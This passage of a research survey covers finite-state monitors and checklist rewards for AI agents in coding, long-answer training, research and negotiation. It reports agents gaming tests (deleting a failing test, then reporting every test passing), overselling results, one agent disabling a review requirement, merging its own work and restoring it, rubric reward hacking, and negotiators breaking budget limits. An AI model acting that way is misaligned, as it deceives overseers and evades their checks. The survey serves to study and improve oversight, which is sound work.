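The code-quality problems look more like a persistent weakness than a side effect of passing the tests. In METR's 2025 study, documentation and formatting were about as bad in attempts that failed the tests as in those that passed. The maintainers' acceptance rates also rose along with the test scores from older to newer models. The test scores may have risen faster, by about 10 points a year, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if only the best model of each period is included.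 In the gridworlds, training similarly raised the hidden reward but raised the visible one more.

A single test at the end is more likely to miss quality that matters only later. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski had agents extend their own programs through a series of new specifications. The agents copied and pasted code instead of reorganizing it, which produced enormous functions that are hard to maintain. A test of the current version doesn't reward making the next change easy. But a model that learned from plenty of hastily written human code might write this way even if it had never been rewarded for passing such tests.

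Shortcuts look more like something agents learn in training. The comparison of the DeepSeek siblings suggests this. All 13 of Thaman's models also took shortcuts more often on harder tasks, as one would expect if agents weigh the effort of doing the work honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect of difficulty for most models in text games.

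Overselling is the hardest behaviour to explain. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that its author may see it more often because he gives agents difficult work that is hard to check. Displacement would explain this, but so would the fact that agents fail more often at difficult work and so have more failures to oversell. The field data can't separate these explanations, because even when a session has no monitor, the model's developer probably trained it on automatic checks.

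### What better checks would add

*Held-out tests*, which the agent can't see, add more propositions of the form f(x) = y. They are good at catching a program that only recognizes the visible examples. If such a program gives the right answer to an unseen input half of the time, it passes ten independent held-out tests with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Held-out tests don't check documentation or style, and many such problems remained in both METR studies, where the agents couldn't see the tests either. Held-out tests also have to be fair. A test that expects an unstated function name does the most harm when it is held out, because the agent can't learn the name by reading the test.

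Locking down the agent's workspace removes shortcuts instead of detecting them. In Thaman's experiments, stricter checks and restricted file access cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). But designers tend to block the route they have seen. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked the recorded shortcut but left the reference solution available by another path. They now run and audit new attempts after each repair. In their three case studies, no attempt against the final version reached the reference solution.

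A human reviewer adds the proposition *approved*, which can reflect almost anything the reviewer notices, including requirements nobody wrote down. Approval is also noisy. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of good human patches, and requiring approval from two independent reviewers would reduce that to 46%. The agent must also be unable to turn off the review. In one of Transluce's cases, an agent removed a project's review requirement, merged its own work, and restored the requirement. An automaton that checked the settings only before and after these steps would not have detected the change.

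The third reply is to require evidence for each claim. A monitor can allow the statement "all tests pass" only in the state *passed*, so that it must follow a successful run on the current code. This would easily catch many plain cases of overselling, provided that the test software writes the record and the agent can't write to it. The agent would also have to make its claims in a fixed form, or a judge model would have to find them in free text. Omissions are harder to catch, because an agent that never mentions the documentation has made no claim that needs evidence. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements. True claims can also mislead, since the agent in run B, which deleted the failing test, could report that all 211 tests pass and attach a genuine log.

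## Research and long answers: checklists used as rewards

A computer can't test a medical explanation or a literature review the way it tests a program, because two good answers may not share a single sentence. So developers often write a checklist, called a *rubric*, for each question and have a judge model decide which items an answer meets. In training, the reward is the weighted share of items that the judge credits.

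### A checklist as a monitor

Suppose a user asks about mild anaemia in pregnancy. The checklist might require the answer to explain that blood plasma increases more than red blood cells, to name three warning signs, and to recommend seeing a doctor. With one proposition per item, the checklist is the LTLf formula

◇plasma ∧ ◇signs ∧ ◇doctor.

Each checklist item needs only a two-state automaton, as does each milestone when milestones can be reached in any order. Few finite-state specifications are simpler. The judge model serves as the labelling function.

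Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give item k a weight wₖ and let gₖ be 1 if the judge finds the item in the answer and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. The reward is

R = (Σ wₖgₖ over items with wₖ > 0, plus Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over items with wₖ < 0) / Σ |wₖ|.

If the three items above have weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that lacks only the warning signs earns 7/10.

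An automaton that only accepts or rejects can't represent weights and partial credit, but a reward machine can, by giving an item's share of the total reward when the item first appears. An item such as "uses clear language" fits a reward machine less well because it isn't an event at any particular step. The judge has to read the whole answer to decide whether the item holds, so nearly all the checking happens in the labelling function.

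Partial credit also changes the incentive, because a long checklist adds reward for each further item met, while the release monitor adds none once a run passes. This brings the checklist closer to the ever-growing reward in the theorem on omitted attributes. By the equal-labels proof, two answers that meet the same items earn the same reward, even if one is three times as long and contains false claims.

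### When the judge credits the wrong items

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same checklists, but these grades were not used in training.

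To measure how much of the credit was undeserved, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let N be 1 for an item that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint, and let J be 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The *exploitation rate* is

Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

summed over all items and prompts. If the new credits have weights 5, 3 and 2 and the whole panel rejects only the item with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

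| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical / science | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Share of all items wrongly credited before training | 10.3% / 19.8% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rates are high from the start partly because the untrained model met few items. On the medical prompts, the panel gave it only about 25% of the available credit, so a judge that wrongly credits 10% of all items gives a large part of its credit by mistake.

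Training with the weak judge still improved the answers, as training on visible rewards did in the gridworlds. The panel's score on the medical prompts rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and then fell to 36%, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with checklists written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

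The undeserved credits fall into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met items (36.0%).** The item asks for several things, and the judge is satisfied with some of them.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim or an explanation that the answer doesn't contain.
- **Imprecise matches (29.4%).** The answer covers the topic, or a related idea, but not the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share for both. Splitting every compound item into separate ones might remove many errors of the first kind, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

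Errors like these do more harm than random noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and treats reward hacking as growth in that bias during training.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 labels per subject, using a score that weights passed and failed items equally. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, and their unanimous verdict scored no higher. The researchers call their exploitation rates a lower bound, but with scores this close, there is little reason to side with the panel when it rejects an item that the strong judge credits. Some of the 15–28% exploitation rate under the strong judge may therefore be deserved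 credit. The rise under the weak judge is more convincing, because GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less often (76 and 75 in the two subjects) and the HealthBench score also fell.

### When nobody wrote the item

Even a perfect judge would miss whatever the checklist omits. To look for this failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel of three judges evaluated each pair twice, preferring the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the checklist but the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

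Without the checklist, the judges also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Unlike the coding studies, this one compared the same model before and after training, which makes it the most direct measurement of displacement so far. After training, the model improved on the quality that the checklist rewarded most and declined on the others.

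The make-up of the checklists may explain this, because items that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the absence of something bad, such as false statements or invented criteria, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "presence" items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers gained the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can add the same sentence to almost any answer. The judges' safety rating didn't rise along with the disclaimers.

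The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, which may explain much of the loss in correctness, because the rating depends on the number of errors. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one is false. At 2.8 times the length and the same error rate, it would make 28 claims, about three of them false, and its rating would drop from 5 to 3. The study's correlations fit this explanation, since answers to the same question that met more "presence" items contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The additional false claims still leave patients worse off.

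In the multitask model's terms, completeness and concision compete, since each added sentence earns credit but makes the answer longer. Some items covered correctness, but they carried only 3.6% of the weight, so a few more facts could easily make up for an error.

The result has several limits. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the exploitation measurements with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again rose by about 25 points from 39%, but they measured the preference reversal only on the 7B model. They trained each configuration only once. All the judges were models, and their instructions without the checklist were not neutral, since they included paying special attention to correctness and scoring a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge without those instructions might have scored the trained model higher, although an operator of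 a medical service would probably want the same priority.

The size of the loss also depends on the questions. In the science run with the strong judge, the overall rating fell by only 0.31. On HealthBench questions, the medical model's overall rating fell by 0.24, and the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Length is a more plausible explanation for the smaller loss on HealthBench than checklist balance, since answers there became only 1.7 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues relate the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced checklists, in which "absence" items carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model wasn't trained on those checklists, and the judges in these comparisons weren't given them, so their balance can't explain the smaller loss.

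The explanation based on the weights is also only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. A direct test would train the same model again with more weight on errors and padding, and check whether correctness and concision still decline.

### What models do without being told

The untrained model wrote fairly concise and relevant answers although no reward covered those qualities. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an operator can rely on such habits. The researchers collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of a task's 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20.

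For 41.1% of combinations of model, prompt and unstated requirement, the model met the requirement at least 98% of the time, which doesn't mean that 41.1% of outputs were satisfactory. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about bad weather. In another conditional example, from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.

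These habits were not stable. Results varied more than twice as much across prompts for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After a model update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. An operator who had never listed that requirement would have had no check to detect the change.

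Yang and colleagues also estimate how many outputs a developer must read to discover a missing requirement. If it matters in a share r of outputs, the model violates it in a share v of those, and the developer notices a violation with probability n, then finding it with 95% probability takes

log(0.05) / log(1 − r·v·n)

outputs. With r = 20%, v = 50% and perfect attention, that is 29 outputs. If the requirement matters in 5% of outputs, the model violates it in 20% of those, and the developer notices half of the violations, the number is about 600.

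Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a complete solution either, because models miss more of them when the list is long. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met 98.7% of requirements on average when each requirement was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. Even so, stating a requirement can be far more effective than training on it. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the checklist in the untrained model's prompt, the panel gave its medical answers 75% of the available credit. Without the checklist in the prompt, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 38%. A developer can only put the checklist in the prompt if it exists before the user asks the question.

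### Revising the checklist during training

Developers can fill gaps in a checklist as training exposes them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to compare answers from the current agent with answers from an earlier version and turn the differences into new items. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only item asks for limewater turning milky. Comparing answers can reveal that this checklist doesn't penalize an irrelevant fact about solubility or reward the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

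Rezaei and colleagues also give a bound that shows what a new item is worth. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of written and unwritten items, and that the judge grades the written ones correctly. Let g be the average training update under the true reward, g′ the update under the checklist, and G the root-mean-square size of the gradient of the log-probability that the agent assigns to its answer. Then

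‖g − g′‖ ≤ G · Σ |wₖ|, summed over the unwritten items.

Adding a missing item with its correct weight lowers the bound by that weight times G. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and nobody knows the total weight of the unwritten items. The method also finds only differences between the answers it compares, so if both contain the same false claim, it won't produce an item to check that claim.

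This method improved results on several benchmarks by up to 8% over a fixed checklist. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested it on other data, where it beat the fixed checklist on one benchmark but scored lower on another (79.0 against 81.2). They argue that a model can recognize an exploited checklist item only if it has a good answer to compare against.

Their own method therefore starts with a reference answer to each question, which GPT-4.1 writes in advance. During training, a judge compares the agent's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the agent has met an item's wording but not its intent, the judge rewrites the item or adds a prohibition. Otherwise, it adds or sharpens an item to cover the most important difference in quality. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the checklist required only that the output be "a script", and the agent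 returned Python code. The judge then added an item requiring a broadcast script, not a programming script.

An answer that violates such a prohibition gets no reward, however well it does on the other items. Violating the prohibition is like entering the state *violated* in the release automaton. The results were worse when the researchers averaged the prohibitions with the other items, because the agent could then make up for a violation by doing well on those items.

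With a fixed checklist, the agent's win rate against the reference answers peaked near step 100 and then declined. With the full method, it reached 47% at step 300 and was still improving. This is good evidence that revision can delay or prevent the decline, but the revision depends on the reference answers. People agreed with the judge's decisions about exploitation 99.1% of the time when the judge had a reference answer and 67.1% when it didn't. A version that only repaired exploited items, without using references, did worse than the fixed checklist on two benchmarks. Part of the benefit may also come from GPT-4.1's knowledge, although training the agent only to imitate the reference answers worked less well.

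An easier remedy is to keep the checklist but randomly remove 30% to 50% of its items at each training step, so that a shortcut doesn't earn credit every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout*. They first confirmed the problem with an 8B model on medical prompts. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Across models of three sizes, dropping items raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and up to 7 on research questions.

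Both judges used checklists, however, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on unwritten requirements. Dropout probably can't help much with those anyway. Yang and colleagues show that, before rescaling, it only multiplies the average incentive by a constant, so a requirement missing from the checklist still has no weight.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs checklists before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training and checks whether the answer's content supports the credit it receives. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains agents to write research reports from sources, updates its checklists because items a model writes from memory may not cover the knowledge a report needs.

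None of these experiments repeats Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison to see whether the losses in correctness and concision disappear. A checklist item that penalizes padding could plausibly help with concision, since it is easy to see that an answer has nearly tripled in length. Factual errors are harder to catch because the judge has to know the truth or have a reliable answer to compare against.

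### Research without a reference answer

In original research, nobody has a reference answer yet. To grade such work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model calls and access to graphics processors. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

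They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the research. A finite-state monitor could therefore have recorded almost every milestone of a research project:

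| Part of the work | What a monitor could certify | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | Hours spent and hypotheses tested | Whether each idea got a fair test |
| Experiments | The runs finished and a script reproduces them | Whether the data suit the question |
| Conclusion | Every number comes from a recorded run | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Review | A review came after the last major edit | Whether the revision answers the main objection |
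| Paper | Page count and genuine references | Whether a reader can tell what matters |
| Significance | No obvious event | Whether the result is worth knowing |

The authors' objections mostly concerned the last column. They criticized hand-picked traits, weakly justified data and unclear writing. In the second project, the agent tried several signals for detecting a change in the data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. Each experiment may have been correct, but a handful of failures can't establish that no signal would work. The authors supplied the research question, so the study didn't test the agent's ability to choose one. It's hard to think of a proposition that would certify this choice, since an important question and a trivial one can lead to the same sequence of searches, experiments and drafts.

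A simple monitor would still have caught some faults before accepting the papers. The instructions set a limit of nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, so a conference would have rejected them without review. The instructions also required each agent to use its one credit for the best available reviewing service, but only one agent did.

The rule about exploration was less useful. In earlier trials, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers barred them from writing for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. In the project on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Removing the exception would have forced the agent to wait the full 48 hours, but it could have done so without considering another idea.

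These failures seem to come from poor judgment about what good research requires, rather than from Goodhart pressure. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. Training on the milestones in the table would probably not have taught them the judgment they lacked. But the study covers only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred approach and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Newer models may do better, though GPT-5.6 Sol, in a further run on the second question with different software, found better data but failed in much the same ways.

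A gate that required a favourable verdict from a judge model would have stopped both papers, but it wouldn't have shown the agents how to write better ones. The agents already had such a reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the reviewer recognizes good research, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

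## Negotiating agents: a valid protocol and a bad deal

In a negotiation, the other side decides whether to accept a deal and may profit from one that is bad for the person the agent represents, whereas a research agent's reviewer gains nothing from letting a bad paper through. The rules of the exchange are still easy to write as an automaton, because there are only a few kinds of message and each has a clear sender.

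### The alternating-offers automaton

In an *alternating-offers* protocol, one side makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or withdraws. If the buyer opens, the automaton looks like this:

| State | Buyer offers | Seller offers | Buyer accepts | Seller accepts | Either withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening | seller to reply | violated | violated | violated | withdrawn |
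| seller to reply | violated | buyer to reply | violated | agreed | withdrawn |
| buyer to reply | seller to reply | violated | agreed | violated | withdrawn |

The talks are over in *agreed* and *withdrawn*, and the monitor passes a run that ends in either.

The automaton enforces turn-taking, since any message out of turn moves it to the *violated* state. It also ensures that an offer binds nobody until the other side accepts it. The acceptance has to refer to the terms of the latest offer, and checking this requires a first-order rule like the one that ties an approval to an amount.

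The protocol as drawn lets the two sides exchange offers forever. To make the talks end, the designer can replace the three states in the table with a count of the offers so far. A limit of eight offers requires nine states, from 0 to 8, and whether the count is odd or even shows whose turn it is. After the eighth offer, the only valid messages are an acceptance and a withdrawal, so a valid run has at most nine messages. If one side stops replying, the monitor has no message to read, so the designer also needs a time-out event that closes the talks.

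### Three deals with the same labels

Suppose the two sides must divide two things, A and B. The buyer values all of A at 8 and all of B at 2, while the seller values A at 2 and B at 8. If they don't agree, both get nothing. In each of these runs, the buyer makes an offer, the seller makes a counter-offer, and the buyer accepts it:

| Buyer asks for | Seller counters with | Buyer's value | Seller's value | Total |
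|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of each | Half of each | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All of A and half of B | All of A and none of B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Half of each | Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the buyer ends up with shares a of A and b of B, the buyer's value is 8a + 2b and the seller's is 2(1 − a) + 8(1 − b). The total is 10 + 6a − 6b, which is highest when the buyer takes all of A and the seller takes all of B. An even split, though it looks reasonable, creates no more total value than giving everything to the seller.

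The equal-labels proof shows that the automaton can't distinguish these runs. If a reward machine gave a reward of 1 for reaching *agreed* and discounted later rewards, the best policy for a buyer who receives the opening offer would be to accept it immediately, whatever its terms.

### Which further requirements fit

An operator can add several rules that protect the buyer:

- **A price ceiling.** A program compares the price in each offer with the limit, and the monitor blocks acceptance above it.
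- **Disclosure before acceptance.** The buyer may not accept until the seller has sent, say, an inspection report. This has the same form as the rule that no refund may come before an approval.
- **Authority limits.** Above a certain amount, the agent needs a manager's approval, and any change in the terms cancels that approval.

The operator can even set a minimum value. If the buyer's own values are known, a program can compute 8a + 2b for each offer, and a minimum of 6 would block both bad deals in the example.

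But a minimum doesn't show whether a better deal was available. Suppose the seller also values A at 8 and B at 2. Every division then totals 10 points, so the even split wastes nothing, whereas in the earlier case it left 6 points unclaimed. The two sides could exchange exactly the same messages in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the messages can't distinguish the two cases. A platform that knew both sides' values could calculate the unclaimed points, but negotiators have good reasons to keep those values private.

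Fairness also depends on both sides' values, and somebody must first choose a standard, such as equal shares or equal gains. Honesty depends on facts outside the talks. If the seller claims a higher bid from someone else, the seller's operator might check this against its own records, but the buyer's monitor usually can't. A seller who wins everything may also lose the customer's next order, and that loss appears only in later runs, if it is recorded at all.

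### Commitment machines

In the early 2000s, the multi-agent systems researchers Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh objected that state-machine protocols fix the order of messages but not their meaning, and proposed *commitment machines* instead. A commitment is something that one party, the debtor, owes another, the creditor. As *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) explains, a commitment protocol defines each message by its effect on commitments, which the parties can create, release, cancel, delegate or assign. In an example from *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019), an acceptance commits the buyer to paying the seller.

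In a commitment machine, the commitments in force determine the state of the conversation. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that such a machine therefore needs no particular start state. Agents can begin in the middle of a protocol if the commitments expected at that point already hold. For example, a seller might ship goods to a regular customer and settle the price afterwards. A commitment machine can allow this, but the alternating-offers automaton would reject the later acceptance if no offer came before it.

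Commitments also extend the check beyond the agreement. If the seller promises all of A and delivers half, its commitment is unfulfilled. The alternating-offers automaton stops checking at *agreed*, so it would miss the shortfall.

The three deals in the example create different commitments, so a commitment machine can distinguish them. It still gives them the same verdict if both sides keep their promises, because giving nothing to a buyer who agreed to get nothing doesn't violate the protocol. Later work let designers mark some states as undesirable, such as one where the buyer has paid and the seller owes nothing. This helps when the commitments alone show that something is wrong, but whether the buyer should have agreed depends on values that the commitments don't record.

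### Budgets and overpayment

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, cars and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget took one of five values, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The instructions told buyers to stay within budget and sellers not to sell below cost. Some agents did so anyway:

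| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No buyer overspent at the two highest budget levels. If the overall rate weights all five levels equally, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20% of negotiations at the other three. These are older models, but a price ceiling would block every such purchase, whichever model was buying, if the monitor read the price correctly. Here the agents wrote in free text, and GPT-4o extracted the price and decided whether the buyer had accepted. An order form with a price field would provide a more reliable label.

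The ceiling would not stop other losses. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget, which their instructions said not to reveal unless necessary. If a product retails for $1,000 and the budget is $1,200, a payment of $1,100 is still under the ceiling. A designer who thinks of this can add a ban on paying above the retail price.

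Buyers with large budgets also won discounts that were up to nearly 9 percentage points smaller, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to settling too early. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't make a valid purchase without a discount.

The stronger agent also tended to get the better price. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less, than DeepSeek-R1 agents did when negotiating with each other. The comparison uses 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the results mostly reflect expensive property.

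### Valid purchases in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a market at Microsoft in which agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The agents can take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay and receive messages. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A customer asks for certain items and amenities and gets no value from a purchase unless it includes all of them. A complete order is worth twice the average price of its items. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $11 on average. The customer gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, but loses $9 by paying $9 at one without it. The payment follows a proposal in both cases, so a monitor that checks only that sequence passes both.

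When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

Agents also chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they offer. If the competing proposals were equally good, the test does not support a conclusion that strong, because the customer loses nothing by accepting the first one. The researchers say the businesses were identical in the accompanying test of search position. A rule that requires three proposals before payment would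 make the agent wait for them, but would not make it compare them.

Some weaker models also paid a business more often when it added invented awards or customer numbers to its description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The study measures customers' gains and does not report how often agents broke a spending limit.

### High agreement rates and poor deals

Newer models almost always reach a deal, but the deals vary widely in quality. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each. The counterpart was a program with a hidden limit and fixed rules for making and accepting offers, so the researchers could calculate how much each agent left unclaimed. If the seller will go down to $80 and the buyer up to $120, there is $40 to divide, and a buyer who pays $92 wins 70% of it. The table shows results for five models and a simple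 program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer:

| Agent | Deals reached when possible | Share of the surplus won | Runs with a serious rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0% |
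| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0% |

A missed deal counts as a share of zero. Serious violations include invalid actions, prices outside the permitted range and offers beyond the agent's own limit. A monitor could check for all of these, but they are a poor guide to how well an agent bargains. GPT-4o-mini had no serious violations and won the smallest share, while GLM-5.1 had more than most and won almost as much as the leader.

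Part of the loss came from how the agents responded to language. Every model won 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less when the counterpart's messages gave informative hints about its attitude, even though the hints never changed the counterpart's chosen price or decision. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led agents to concede too much.

When agents negotiate only a price, they divide a fixed surplus, so a worse result for one side is a better one for the other. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, studied deals in which both sides can lose, as in the even split of A and B. Their 160 tasks combine price with terms such as delivery time, lease length and return policy, which the two sides value differently. Each message contains a complete contract, and the agents have a deal when both propose the same one.

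Five models ran out of time in 0.6% to 8.2% of the tasks, but their agreements captured, on average, only 57% to 67% of the highest possible joint gain. The even split in the example would score 62.5% on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but many of these strongly favoured one side. No model made deals that were both efficient and fairly balanced more than 8.9% of the time.

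Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept harmful terms outside the contract's fixed fields. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause in the accompanying text, such as a right to refunds for a century. A monitor that read only the fields would miss the clause, and the offer would look excellent. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, acting as sellers, consistently refused such clauses. The test was small and the buyer didn't adapt its attack, but the result shows that a capable agent can protect its operator against a term that the monitor doesn't check.

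### A protocol checker between two negotiators

No experiment seems to have tested an explicit finite-state monitor on language-model negotiators. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) came closest in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, where they placed a checker between two agents. They don't call it an automaton, but an automaton could enforce its rules on turns and deadlines. If a message breaks a hard rule, the checker sends it back to the agent that wrote it. It only flags an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, since the sender may have intended the concession.

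Their main task resembles the division of A and B. Each issue has 100 units, and each side values one issue at 2 points per unit and the other at 1. The best division is worth 400 points in total and the even split 300, or 75%. They ran 30 negotiations for each model and condition. Among those that ended in agreement, the averages, with standard deviations in percentage points, were:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
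|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Protocol without checker | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Protocol with checker | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

Every negotiation that used the protocol ended in agreement, with or without the checker. Adding the checker raised the average by 2.4 points for one model and lowered it by 0.7 for the other, but with 30 runs, both differences could easily be chance. The checker made the smaller model's deals clearly more uniform. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect in the larger model, but the spread fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which is too little to establish that.

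The protocol may have helped the larger model find better trades. But the prompt for free conversation also left out explicit advice to look for them, so message order may not explain the difference. This is weak evidence about monitors in general, because both models are small and each negotiated only with a copy of itself.

In a separate auction test, three agents bid for an item. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so each agent did best by bidding exactly what the item was worth to it. With both models, the item always went to the agent that valued it most, at 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 90 in only one and ranged from 75 to 100. Checking only who won would miss this difference. An operator could catch it by comparing its own agent's bid with the value it gave that agent, but couldn't do this for the other bidders.
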